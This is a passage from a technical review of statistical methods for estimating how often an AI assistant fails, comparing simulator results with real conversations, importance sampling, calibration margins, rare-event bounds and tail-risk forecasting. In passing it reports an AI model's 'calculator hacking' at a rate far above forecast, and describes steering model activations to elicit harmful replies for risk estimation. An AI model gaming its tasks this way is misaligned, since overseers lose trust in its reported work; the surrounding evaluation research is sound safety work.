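For the tomato policy, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. The variances in the table imply that an interval based on a bell curve would have saved more than 40% of the trials for this policy and about a third for π₀ with four positions. Guaranteeing validity therefore reduced the gain substantially.

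In the last row, the gap between simulation and reality was too unpredictable for simulation to help. π₀ had an average real score of 0.983, so there was little variation to predict, and subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. No version of SureSim beat real trials alone. A developer whose assistant rarely fails may have the same problem.

Badithela and colleagues also criticise the intervals in *Sim2Val*, which rely on a variance estimated from the data. If that estimate is too low in a small sample, the interval is too narrow. To check coverage, they used two versions of a simulator with different lighting and treated one as reality. Coverage of the control-variate intervals appeared to fall as they added simulations. This evidence is tentative because they estimated the "true" average from only 400 held-out cases.

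### Correcting with logs from an old policy

Pairs normally require real results from the new policy. When a developer has only logs from an old one, importance sampling can take their place. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, do this with a method called DR-PPI, which has four steps:

1. Split the logged trajectories in half and fit a generative model to the first half.
2. Run the new policy in that model and average the returns.
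3. For each trajectory in the second half, multiply its real return by its importance weight, and subtract the average simulated return from the same starting state. Add the average of these differences to the result of step 2.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

The simulator's bias cancels as it does in ordinary PPI, because the weighted returns represent the new policy on average. DR-PPI works on the same principle as the doubly robust estimator and also needs logs that include the actions the new policy would take.

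Mandyam and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem, a simulator of sepsis treatment, the HalfCheetah running task, and hospital records of potassium treatment. The table gives the lengths of their 95% intervals.

| Task | Importance sampling, real data only | Synthetic data added without correction | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1,930 | 55 (missed the true value) | 1,918 |
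| Sepsis | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 281.9 | 151.9 (missed) | 281.8 |
| Potassium treatment | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Treating synthetic trajectories as real gave very short intervals that missed the true value in all four tasks. DR-PPI's intervals covered the true value in 96–98% of repetitions, with 25 or 50 repetitions per task. But they were much shorter than importance sampling's only for sepsis, where a standard doubly robust interval from real data alone was almost as short, at 1.23. Improving the simulator does not remove the noise in the importance weights, so synthetic data will probably help little when the new policy is very different from the one that produced the real data.

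The old policy's action probabilities also have to be accurate. In the inventory task, the old policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 9% each. When Mandyam and colleagues made ten of these probabilities wrong by two percentage points, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 82%.

### Conditions on the paired cases

PPI tolerates any error in the simulator, but it needs the right kind of real data. The developer should check four conditions.

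**The pairs must be a random sample of the target population**, and the simulated cases must come from that population too. SureSim's experiment met this condition only approximately, because the extra objects came from a different collection. For π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. Correcting for this difference moves the estimate from 0.825, the average in real trials, to about 0.78. If the extra objects were harder than those the robot would meet in practice, the correction made the estimate worse.

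Song and colleagues made selection depend on the outcome by making expensive homes more likely to have a recorded price in a dataset of 46,418 housing observations. Every method they tried was then biased, including the analysis of real prices alone. The refund assistant's pairs would have the same selection problem if they came from customer complaints.

**The correction assumes that nobody has tuned the simulator on the pairs.** Suppose the developer sees that the simulated customers are too patient and edits their instructions until the simulated failure rate in the 400 pairs matches the real one. The gap in those pairs is now close to zero, but it may still be large elsewhere, and a correction based on the same pairs would miss it.

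Song and colleagues measured this effect with a model of housing prices. They first trained the model on 1,000 outside cases plus the 1,000 cases they later used for the correction. The nominal 90% intervals for three of four regression coefficients then covered the true values only about half the time. With 23,000 outside cases, coverage stayed above 90%, because the reused cases had less influence on the model. The developer can avoid the problem by tuning on half of the pairs and correcting with the other half.

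**The cases are independent.** If a few customers supply most of the 400 conversations, the developer should treat each customer as one observation, as with the simulated profiles earlier.

The bell curve is a good approximation only when there are enough failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2%, the simulator's is 0.1%, and every simulated failure is also a real one. In 45% of samples of 400 pairs, there are no failures, real or simulated. Every difference is then zero, so the formula gives the correction a standard error of zero. That leaves the simulator's own interval, about 0.08% to 0.12%, which misses the true rate. SureSim's intervals avoid this problem but are wider.

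Song and colleagues describe the first two conditions as largely untestable. A developer can compare the paired cases with the rest on recorded features, but they have to justify the conditions mainly by how the data were collected. The real outcomes must also be correct, because PPI removes the simulator's errors but not a grader's mistakes about real conversations.

### Getting pairs before full release

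For a release decision, the pairs must come from the candidate model in real use. Replaying old conversations doesn't produce such pairs, because no real customer responds to the new assistant. The developer can recruit consenting testers or use a *staged rollout*, which gives the new model to a small share of users and then widens access in steps. Either way, real people encounter the model's failures before the developer has measured them. In the example, the 400 real conversations included 32 forbidden refunds.

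Testers may differ from the public in ways that affect the failure rate. Suppose the simulator's failure rate is 4% for every kind of customer. The real rate is also 4% for customers who keep to their original request, but 24% for those who change it halfway through. If 20% of the public but only 5% of testers change their request, the real failure rate is 8% for the public and 5% for testers. The corrected estimate then converges to 5% as the number of testers grows.

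Weighting can fix this if the developer records who changes a request and knows what share of the public does. Each tester who changes a request would count four times (20%/5%), and each of the others 0.84 times (80%/95%). This increases the variance, because a few people then have a large influence. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody has recorded, as the vaccination surveys showed.

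A staged rollout avoids much of this problem if the developer assigns users at random, but not if it goes country by country or starts with volunteers or paying customers. Even a random rollout provides data only from the period when it runs, so it can miss seasonal requests and changes in how people use the assistant once they are used to it.

During a rollout, the developer will probably check the results repeatedly and stop or expand the rollout when they seem clear. Ordinary intervals don't allow for this. With ten equally spaced checks, at least one 95% interval misses the true rate about 19% of the time. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) combines PPI with the betting approach to produce intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks. An *e-value* is like the gambler's money. It averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true,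 so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.

One application is monitoring whether a deployed model's risk exceeds a safe level. In a rollout, an automatic grader could judge every conversation while a person reviews a random sample. If the person reviews one conversation in two, each difference between the two verdicts counts twice, which corrects the grader's errors on average. The developer may improve the grader or change the review rate during the rollout, as long as each decision uses only earlier data. Smaller bets lower the minimum review rate but make evidence accumulate more slowly.

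### Reusing an earlier model's correction

Before the rollout begins, the developer may have pairs only for the earlier assistant, and a correction based on them may not suit the new one. Suppose the earlier assistant failed in 6% of simulated cases and 9% of real ones, and the new one fails in 4% of simulated cases. Adding the earlier gap of 3 points gives a forecast of 7%, while multiplying by the earlier ratio of 1.5 gives 6%. The developer can't tell from the earlier pairs which correction is right, and in the example above the rate estimated from real cases is 8%, higher than either forecast.

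Both forecasts assume that the simulator's error stays the same when the assistant changes. PPI doesn't test this assumption, and an interval calculated from the earlier pairs accounts only for the sampling error in the earlier gap.

A correction learned from one policy may be wrong for another. In Badithela and colleagues' results, with the same robot and simulator, the real score exceeded the simulated one by 5.8 points for the tomato policy and by 0.5 points for π₀ with four starting positions. Without the hardest position, the gap for π₀ was 5.1 points, because the simulator had been too optimistic about that position and too pessimistic about the others. Some of this variation may be chance. In the video world model that Quevedo and colleagues tested, however, the error changed direction between familiar and unfamiliar policies, so a correction learned from the familiar policy would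 have made the forecasts for the others worse.

A borrowed correction is more likely to suit a new assistant that differs only slightly from its predecessor than one with new tools or a new training method. If the developer has pairs for several earlier assistants, the spread of their gaps gives some idea of how wrong a borrowed correction could be, and so how large a margin to add until the new assistant has its own pairs.

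## Adding a margin for simulator error

A developer with no real results from the new assistant can't measure the simulator's error, but can still widen the interval to allow for it. The extra width has to be based on something outside the simulation, such as the developer's own judgement, the size of the errors in earlier forecasts, an assumed limit on how far reality lies from the simulator, or how much several simulators disagree.

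### A discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wrote the simulator's error into the equation for the data:

y = η(x, β) + δ(x) + ε.

Here y is a real measurement under conditions x, η(x, β) is the simulator's output when its parameter is β, and ε is measurement noise. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the gap between reality and the simulator at the parameter's true value. Nobody knows its shape, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves. They then inferred β and δ together from the data.

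Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested this on an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator includes no losses, so its output is βx. Friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The parameter β is a physical quantity, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65.

In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) first fits the simulator without a discrepancy term. The table gives his estimates of β and their standard deviations.

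| Efforts measured | 31 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

The last column contains the pseudo-true values, which depend on where the analyst measured. With 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. The one estimate close to 0.65 is there by chance, and more data would move it away.

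Adding the discrepancy term makes the posterior for β much wider, and it no longer grows more confident in a wrong value. But in O'Hagan's example it still misses 0.65, and more data doesn't make it more precise. The reason is that any value of β fits the data perfectly if δ makes up the difference:

| Effort | Real output | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
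| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 3.00 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

Even unlimited data would reveal only the real output, which is the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy, so the split between them depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies, so it gives more weight to 0.55 than to the true 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reports an average estimate of 0.535 with this kind of prior and 31 measurements, which is further from the truth than the estimate without a discrepancy term.

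Using knowledge of friction improves the estimate. Friction causes no loss at zero effort, and the loss grows with effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built this into the prior by requiring δ to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and a negative slope at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. This raises the average estimate to 0.641.

Li and Xiong consider such conditions on slopes hard to obtain in practice. Their own method requires the analyst to specify the average discrepancy over some range of efforts. Assuming an average of zero over the whole range gives an estimate of 0.574. Assuming zero only for efforts up to 1, where friction matters less, gives 0.629, and using the true average gives 0.650. They also show that β can't be identified if the average is left unspecified.

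According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), statisticians raised this problem in the published discussion of the 2001 paper that introduced the method. *Elastic Bayesian Model Calibration* (2023) advises that the prior must tightly constrain either the parameters or the discrepancy. The problem is harder when real data are scarce. *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2026) considers models with only a few reference results to compare against, where infinitely many discrepancies fit those results exactly.

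An analyst who wants predictions may not care about β. For efforts within the measured range, the discrepancy term works well, and O'Hagan's predictions at an effort of 1.5 improve with more data. Beyond that range, the data contain no information about δ, so the prediction relies on the fitted simulator, with a wide interval that may still be too narrow. His second example shows how large the error can be without a discrepancy term. An object in a hot medium warms and then cools, and the analyst has 91 measurements from the early part of the warming. The fitted simulator predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

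A new assistant lies outside the measured range in the same sense. The developer can use logs from the earlier assistant to estimate the simulator's error for that assistant, but for the new one, the posterior for the discrepancy is little more than the prior. Suppose the new assistant fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. If the developer's prior for the discrepancy in the failure rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the 95% interval is 2.0% to 6.0%. With a standard deviation of two points, it is 0.1% to 7.9%. Monte Carlo error adds almost nothing to either interval, so the width depends almost entirely on the developer's choice of prior.

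The choice of margin is easier to defend if the developer knows the direction of the simulator's error. For example, if the simulator leaves out only customers who change their request, and such customers can only make failures more likely, the true failure rate is at least as high as the simulated one. The developer still doesn't know how much higher it is.

### Errors in earlier cases

A developer with a record of earlier forecasts can use the errors in those forecasts instead of a prior. The past errors and the next one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

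Suppose the developer has k earlier errors, each equal to the real failure rate minus the forecast. If the new error is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to take any rank among the k + 1. The chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1/(k + 1). Adding the largest earlier error to the new forecast gives an upper bound on the real failure rate that holds with probability at least k/(k + 1), whatever the distribution of the errors.

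A 95% bound requires k/(k + 1) to be at least 0.95, so k, the number of past errors, must be at least 19. Nine past errors support a 90% bound, and three support only a 75% bound. An interval from the smallest to the largest past error needs at least 39 errors to reach 95%, because the new error can fall outside at either end.

Multiplying the largest error by a safety factor doesn't remove the need for at least 19 errors. For any factor, some distributions have values so extreme that the new error exceeds the multiple almost as often as it exceeds the largest earlier error. With fewer than 19 errors, the only 95% upper bound on the failure rate that holds for every distribution is the trivial one, 100%. A developer can get a tighter bound from fewer errors by assuming, for example, that they follow a bell curve, but a handful of errors is too few to test that assumption.

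The 95% is also an average over possible records. In about 38% of records with 19 errors, the largest error is below the 95th percentile of the error distribution, so the bound it gives would hold for less than 95% of new cases. To be 95% confident of avoiding this, the developer needs a record of at least 59 errors.

No AI developer has published forecast errors for close to 19 comparable releases. OpenAI's GPT-5-series study provides 60 errors from only three releases, and the 20 categories within each release share the same software, conversations and grader. Suppose one release in five has a software fault that makes all its errors much larger than usual. The chance that three past releases lacked the fault and the next one has it is 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 10%. The bound would then fail in nearly every category at once. If all 60 errors were exchangeable with the new one, the chance that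 the new error exceeds them all would be only 1.6%.

Successive releases may not be exchangeable either, because developers change their models, products and simulation methods between them.

### Many past survey questions

Survey research has far more past cases. Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, treat each survey question as a case and compare language models' answers with people's. The true average answer to a question is unknown because only a sample of people answered it. Their method allows for this in three steps:

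1. For each past question, calculate a confidence interval for the true average answer.
2. Find the value in that interval that is furthest from the simulated average, and record the discrepancy between the two.
3. Sort the recorded discrepancies. The resulting *quantile curve* shows, for each percentage of questions, a bound on the simulator's discrepancy.

Some confidence intervals miss the true average, which can make the recorded discrepancy too small. Iyengar and colleagues compensate by reading the curve at a higher point. If the intervals' average coverage is γ, they read it at γτ + (1 − γ) to get a bound for a share τ of new questions. With 87% coverage, they read a 95% bound at about the 95.7th percentile.

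They applied the method to 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with answers scaled from −1 to 1. For each question, they took 200 simulated answers from each of four models and up to 500 human answers. GPT-4o had the lowest curve throughout. GPT-5 mini was close behind but made large errors on some unusual questions, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 did worse. All four models outperformed random answers on over 80% of the questions, but not on the hardest ones. In another example, several models did worse than random answers overall. An average error would not have shown which models had a few very large errors.

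The bounds depend heavily on the number of people per question. With 500 people, the confidence interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the sample average. With 50 people, it extends about 0.28, so the method would report a large discrepancy even for a perfect simulator. Iyengar and colleagues checked this against all available respondents, up to 96,220 per question. The bounds were much too high with 50 people and considerably tighter with 500 or more.

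Their formal guarantee for a finite number of questions is weaker than the curves suggest, because the curves use a large-sample approximation. With 235 questions, their theorem can guarantee at most about 90% coverage, with 95% confidence, even if the bound is set to the largest recorded discrepancy. Reaching 95% coverage would take about 1,000 questions. Much of that number is due to loose inequalities in the proof, since 59 questions would be enough if the errors were known exactly. Iyengar and colleagues call tightening the inequalities a priority.

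Huang and colleagues use past questions to choose how many simulated answers, k̂, to put into an ordinary confidence interval. They choose k̂ so that the intervals are wide enough to allow for the gap between the model's answers and people's, which avoids the false precision in their 40% and 60% example. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret k̂ as the number of people the language model is worth.

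Suppose the refund assistant's failure rate is about 4%, and the simulator's errors across comparable past cases have a standard deviation of two percentage points. Then even unlimited simulation estimates the failure rate only about as precisely as 96 real conversations would.

Both methods assume that the new case comes from the same population as the past ones. For survey questions, this is plausible if the topics and respondents stay similar. For the refund assistant, it depends on what counts as a case. Pairs from 200 types of request could provide a bound for a new type of request to the *same* assistant. If the new case is a new assistant, the developer has only one past case, because changing the assistant may change the simulator's errors for all 200 types together.

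### The worst case near the simulator

A third kind of margin requires a limit on how far the simulator's distribution of conversations can be from the real one, but no record of past errors. The developer considers every distribution within that limit and reports the highest and lowest failure rates among them. If the limit is correct, the true rate must lie in that range.

The KL divergence is a common measure of this distance. For a simulated failure rate q and a maximum divergence of ρ, called the *radius*, the possible real rates p are those that satisfy

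p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ ρ.

The formula uses only failure rates, but the range is the same when the limit applies to whole conversations. The worst distribution keeps the simulator's conversations and simply gives more weight to those that end in failure. With a radius of 0.01, the formula gives the following ranges:

| Simulated failure rate | Lowest possible real rate | Highest possible real rate | Highest rate divided by simulated rate |
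|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 1.1 |
| 4% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | Almost 0% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.82% | 8.2 |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.38% | 38 |

The same radius allows a much larger relative error for rare failures than for common ones. Raising a failure rate from 0.01% to 0.38% changes the outcome of fewer than four conversations in 1,000, so it hardly affects the divergence. A simulator with a small divergence from reality can therefore be wrong about the rate of a rare failure by a factor of 38.

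Choosing the radius requires real conversations with the new assistant, because the divergence is an average over the real distribution. Iyengar and colleagues also use KL sets for some of their surveys, and the size of those sets depends on the number of real answers. For a yes-or-no question with n real answers, the radius of a 95% set is about 3.7/n. If a developer used the number of simulated conversations as n, 10,000 runs would give a radius of 0.00037. That radius would shrink towards zero with more runs, because it would measure only Monte Carlo error.

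The developer could estimate the divergence from the earlier assistant's logs, but would have to assume that it stays the same for the new assistant. Errors also accumulate, as they do in environment models, so a divergence of 0.0001 per message becomes 0.01 over 100 messages.

For some simulators, no finite radius is large enough. If simulated customers never change their request but some real customers do, those conversations have zero probability in the simulator, and the divergence is infinite. The worst-case range then leaves out the customers who cause the failures. A developer can instead use a distance that stays finite, such as the largest difference in the probability of any event. If that difference is at most one percentage point, a simulated failure rate of 0.01% means the real rate could be as high as 1.01%, and the developer still has to justify the one-point limit.

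### Disagreement between simulators

The developer could also build several simulators, perhaps with different language models as the customer, and use the range of their results as the margin. A National Academies report on policy simulation describes a similar practice in which analysts replace one component of a model with plausible alternatives. It warns that the range can understate the uncertainty because the analysts may have missed some alternatives. The range can also overstate the uncertainty if the original component is much closer to the truth than the alternatives.

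Suppose five simulators estimate failure rates of 3.4%, 3.8%, 4.0%, 4.3% and 4.5%, but the true rate is 8%. The estimates are too low because none of the simulators includes customers who change their request. Each simulator's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part moves all five estimates by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them.

The effect on coverage depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose each simulator's error is a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. With many simulators, the variance of their answers is (1 − c)σ², while the squared error of their average is typically cσ². An interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations of the answers to either side of the average then has the following coverage:

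| Correlation between errors | Coverage of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 49% |

The developer can't estimate the correlation from the simulators' answers, since a small spread could mean that all the simulators are accurate or that they share a large error, and adding more simulators of the same kind doesn't help. The standard error of the average shrinks as the number of simulators grows, so if the developer uses it instead, coverage falls towards zero whenever there is a shared error.

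Simulators are often likely to share errors, because the developer may fit them all to the same logs or give them the same instructions, and language models learn from overlapping text and are similarly trained to be polite. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested as simulated users were wrong in the same direction.

If two simulators' long-run rates differ by d, at least one of them must be wrong by d/2 or more, so disagreement gives a lower limit on the error. In one τ-bench experiment, changing the user model moved an agent's success rate by nearly nine points, so at least one of the models is probably off by more than four points. Agreement between simulators doesn't limit how large their error could be.

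### Tests for a wrong model

A developer might hope to avoid adding a margin by testing the simulator for misspecification. Several tests compare a fitted model with real data. A *posterior predictive check* is a Bayesian version of the surrogate-data check on the incident counts. *Residual diagnostics* examine the differences between observations and predictions. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term if these differences form a smooth or correlated pattern, then checking whether the term improves the model.

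A failed test shows that something is wrong and may show where, but a passed test is much weaker evidence because the sample may just have been too small. O'Hagan's machine is an example. The standard deviations of his estimates imply measurement noise of about 0.25, while the best straight line stays within 0.1 of the real output for efforts up to 4. With 31 measurements, even a test designed for this curve would detect it only about one time in five. Yet the 95% interval for β would almost never contain 0.65, and the line's prediction at an effort of 6 would be 13% too high.

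A test may also examine the wrong feature. *Robust Output Analysis with Monte-Carlo Methodology* (Vahdat and Shashaani, 2022) simulates a warehouse that reorders when its stock falls below 20 units. It uses two sets of demand data, both averaging 30 units per period. One set followed a Poisson distribution and the other added noise to Poisson demand, but both passed a goodness-of-fit test for the Poisson distribution.

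Vahdat and Shashaani then fitted a Poisson distribution to each set and calculated intervals for the average cost. To allow for fitting error, they widened some of the intervals by resampling the demand data. The widened intervals contained the true cost when demand was Poisson and there were enough data, but they still missed it with the noisy demand.

Using noisy demand instead of Poisson demand changed the expected cost by roughly 2% to 3%, depending on how much stock the warehouse ordered. This was enough to affect decisions, because restocking to 45 units was the most expensive of four policies under Poisson demand and the second cheapest under noisy demand.

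Vahdat and Shashaani's own method estimates and removes the bias by comparing the fitted distribution with the real demand data. In this experiment, its intervals contained the true cost for both kinds of demand at every sample size. But the method assumes that the rest of the simulation, such as the ordering rules and the costs, is correct. The refund assistant's developer can't assume that, because the simulated customers' replies to the new assistant might also be wrong.

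Testing the failure rate directly is more relevant than testing the data's general shape, but a non-significant result doesn't bound the bias. Suppose the earlier assistant failed in 5% of 400 real conversations and 4% of 400 simulated ones. The simulator passes because the difference is far from significant (p ≈ 0.5), but the 95% interval for the real rate minus the simulated rate runs from −1.9 to 3.9 percentage points. The simulator could therefore be understating the earlier assistant's failure rate by almost four points. The test also uses no data from the new assistant.

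## Rare failures and release decisions

The refund assistant's failures are common enough to count, but the most serious failures may never appear in a test. Suppose the developer also checks whether the assistant reveals one customer's payment details to another, and finds no leaks in 10,000 simulated conversations. The textbook standard error is then zero, so the resulting interval for the leak rate has no width.

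### The rule of three

A better bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean record would not be very surprising. If each of n independent conversations fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

where the last step uses log(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. This is the *rule of three*. Ten thousand clean conversations give a bound of 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

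Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for such effects, how many patients it studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of the assistant. If the grader catches half the leaks, the bound doubles to 0.06%. If the conversations come from 100 customer profiles and conversations with the same profile always succeed or fail together, n is effectively 100 and the bound rises to 3%.

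Unlike the patients in a trial, the customers here are simulated, so the rule bounds the simulator's failure rate r. The bound on the real rate θ is

θ ≤ (θ/r) × 3/n.

The simulator gives no information about θ/r. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the real rate was 21 times OpenAI's forecast. The same ratio here would raise the developer's bound from 0.03% to 0.63%. If the simulated customers never do the thing that triggers a leak, r is zero, and a clean record of any length gives no bound on the real rate.

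Even with a perfect simulator, bounding a failure rate at one in a million would take three million conversations without a failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest that future versions of their method could sample more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct for the oversampling.

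### Sampling that favours failures

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this idea to a model's replies. For a given prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful reply in four steps:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference to the activations produces an altered model that misbehaves more often.
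2. Keep the altered model close to the original by blending their word probabilities, or by letting the altered model write only the start of each reply.
3. Use a tenth of the prompts to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point.
4. Sample replies from the altered model and reweight them.

The last step is importance sampling, which uses the altered model as the behaviour policy and a judge model to classify replies as harmful or not. Anyone with access to the original model's parameters can calculate a reply's exact probability under both models, so the importance weights are known.

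Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. They compared their estimates of the probability of a harmful reply with the rate among 10,000 ordinarily sampled replies per request. The estimates generally matched that rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also report estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the reference rate is too noisy to confirm estimates that small. At that probability, 10,000 replies contain one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time, and the comparison left out requests with none.

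The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many runs is right, but a single run can be far off. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and half of its harmful replies are of a kind that the altered model writes once in 10,000 times. About 95% of runs with 500 samples will include no reply of that kind, so their estimates will be about half the true rate. In most of the other runs, one such reply will make the estimate about ten times too high. A developer with one run will therefore probably see a low estimate and a narrow interval.

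A few samples per prompt aren't enough to find rare failures. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, both from September 2026, continue this line of work.

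### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

A deployed model also receives far more prompts than a developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large set will be from a much smaller set. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. The method has four steps:

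1. Measure p for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest p among n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the worst 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the method predicts 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst 0.01% and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for the worst 0.001%.

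In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make the substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

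But the misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. They were also right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

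A deployment can be unsafe even if every prompt has a low probability of failure. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

### Errors that remain

Both methods reduce sampling error, but neither corrects for differences between test prompts and real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts between them.

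Angell and colleagues' own results show how large the effect of such a shift could be. They had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability rose from 0.02% to 45%. They also used some of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. But the split was random, so most of the rewordings in the second group probably closely resembled some in the first. Customers who ask for different things would be a harder test of the predictions.

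The same limit applies to longer conversations. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method by having a simulated user write the messages between the assistant's replies. The weights would then correct for the altered assistant, but not for any difference between simulated and real users. A judge that misses some harmful replies would also make both methods' estimates too low.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

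Williams and colleagues also tried to bound the rates of failures that the developer did not know to look for. They preregistered the hypothesis that any new type of misbehaviour would occur in less than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. After the release, they ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type.

The 0.003% figure depends on two assumptions as well as the sample size. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the audit would catch every type that appeared at least ten times. To have 95% confidence about all ten types together, they allowed each a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A type has that chance when its expected count is about 20, and 20/700,000 is 0.0029%.

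The same calculation with other assumptions gives these thresholds:

| Appearances needed for the audit to catch a type | Maximum number of new types | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0029% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0034% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.0100% |

The bound depends heavily on the audit's sensitivity and hardly at all on the number of types of misbehaviour. The evidence for that sensitivity is the retrospective test on calculator hacking. At its rate in GPT-5.4, this behaviour would appear about 246 times in 700,000 replies, so finding it doesn't show that the audit would catch a behaviour that appeared ten times. The audit provides no bound for a type of misbehaviour it can't detect at all.

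Because the conversations were real, this bound doesn't depend on the unknown ratio θ/r. But it was available only after the release. Each new type could also still occur up to 29 times per million replies, and ten types just below that rate could together occur nearly 290 times per million.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Developers often test several versions of a system and release the one with the best score. Suppose ten candidates all have a true failure rate of 4%, and the simulator's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the lowest of the ten errors is 1.54 points below zero, so the chosen candidate will appear to fail about 2.5% of the time.

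With 10,000 runs per candidate, the interval around 2.5% extends only 0.3 points to either side. Such an interval contains the true 4% about 30% of the time for a randomly picked candidate, but only about 1% of the time for the candidate with the best score. Widening the interval to 1.96 points on either side allows for the simulator's error, but it still contains the best-scoring candidate's true rate only 78% of the time instead of 95%. On average, the best score makes its candidate look better than it is by 0.6 points with two candidates and 2.5 points with a hundred.

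Running the winner again in the same simulator doesn't correct the overstatement, because the simulator will make the same error. The overstatement is smaller when the candidates' errors are correlated, because errors they share don't affect which one is chosen. A correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half, but the shared error remains in the winner's estimate.

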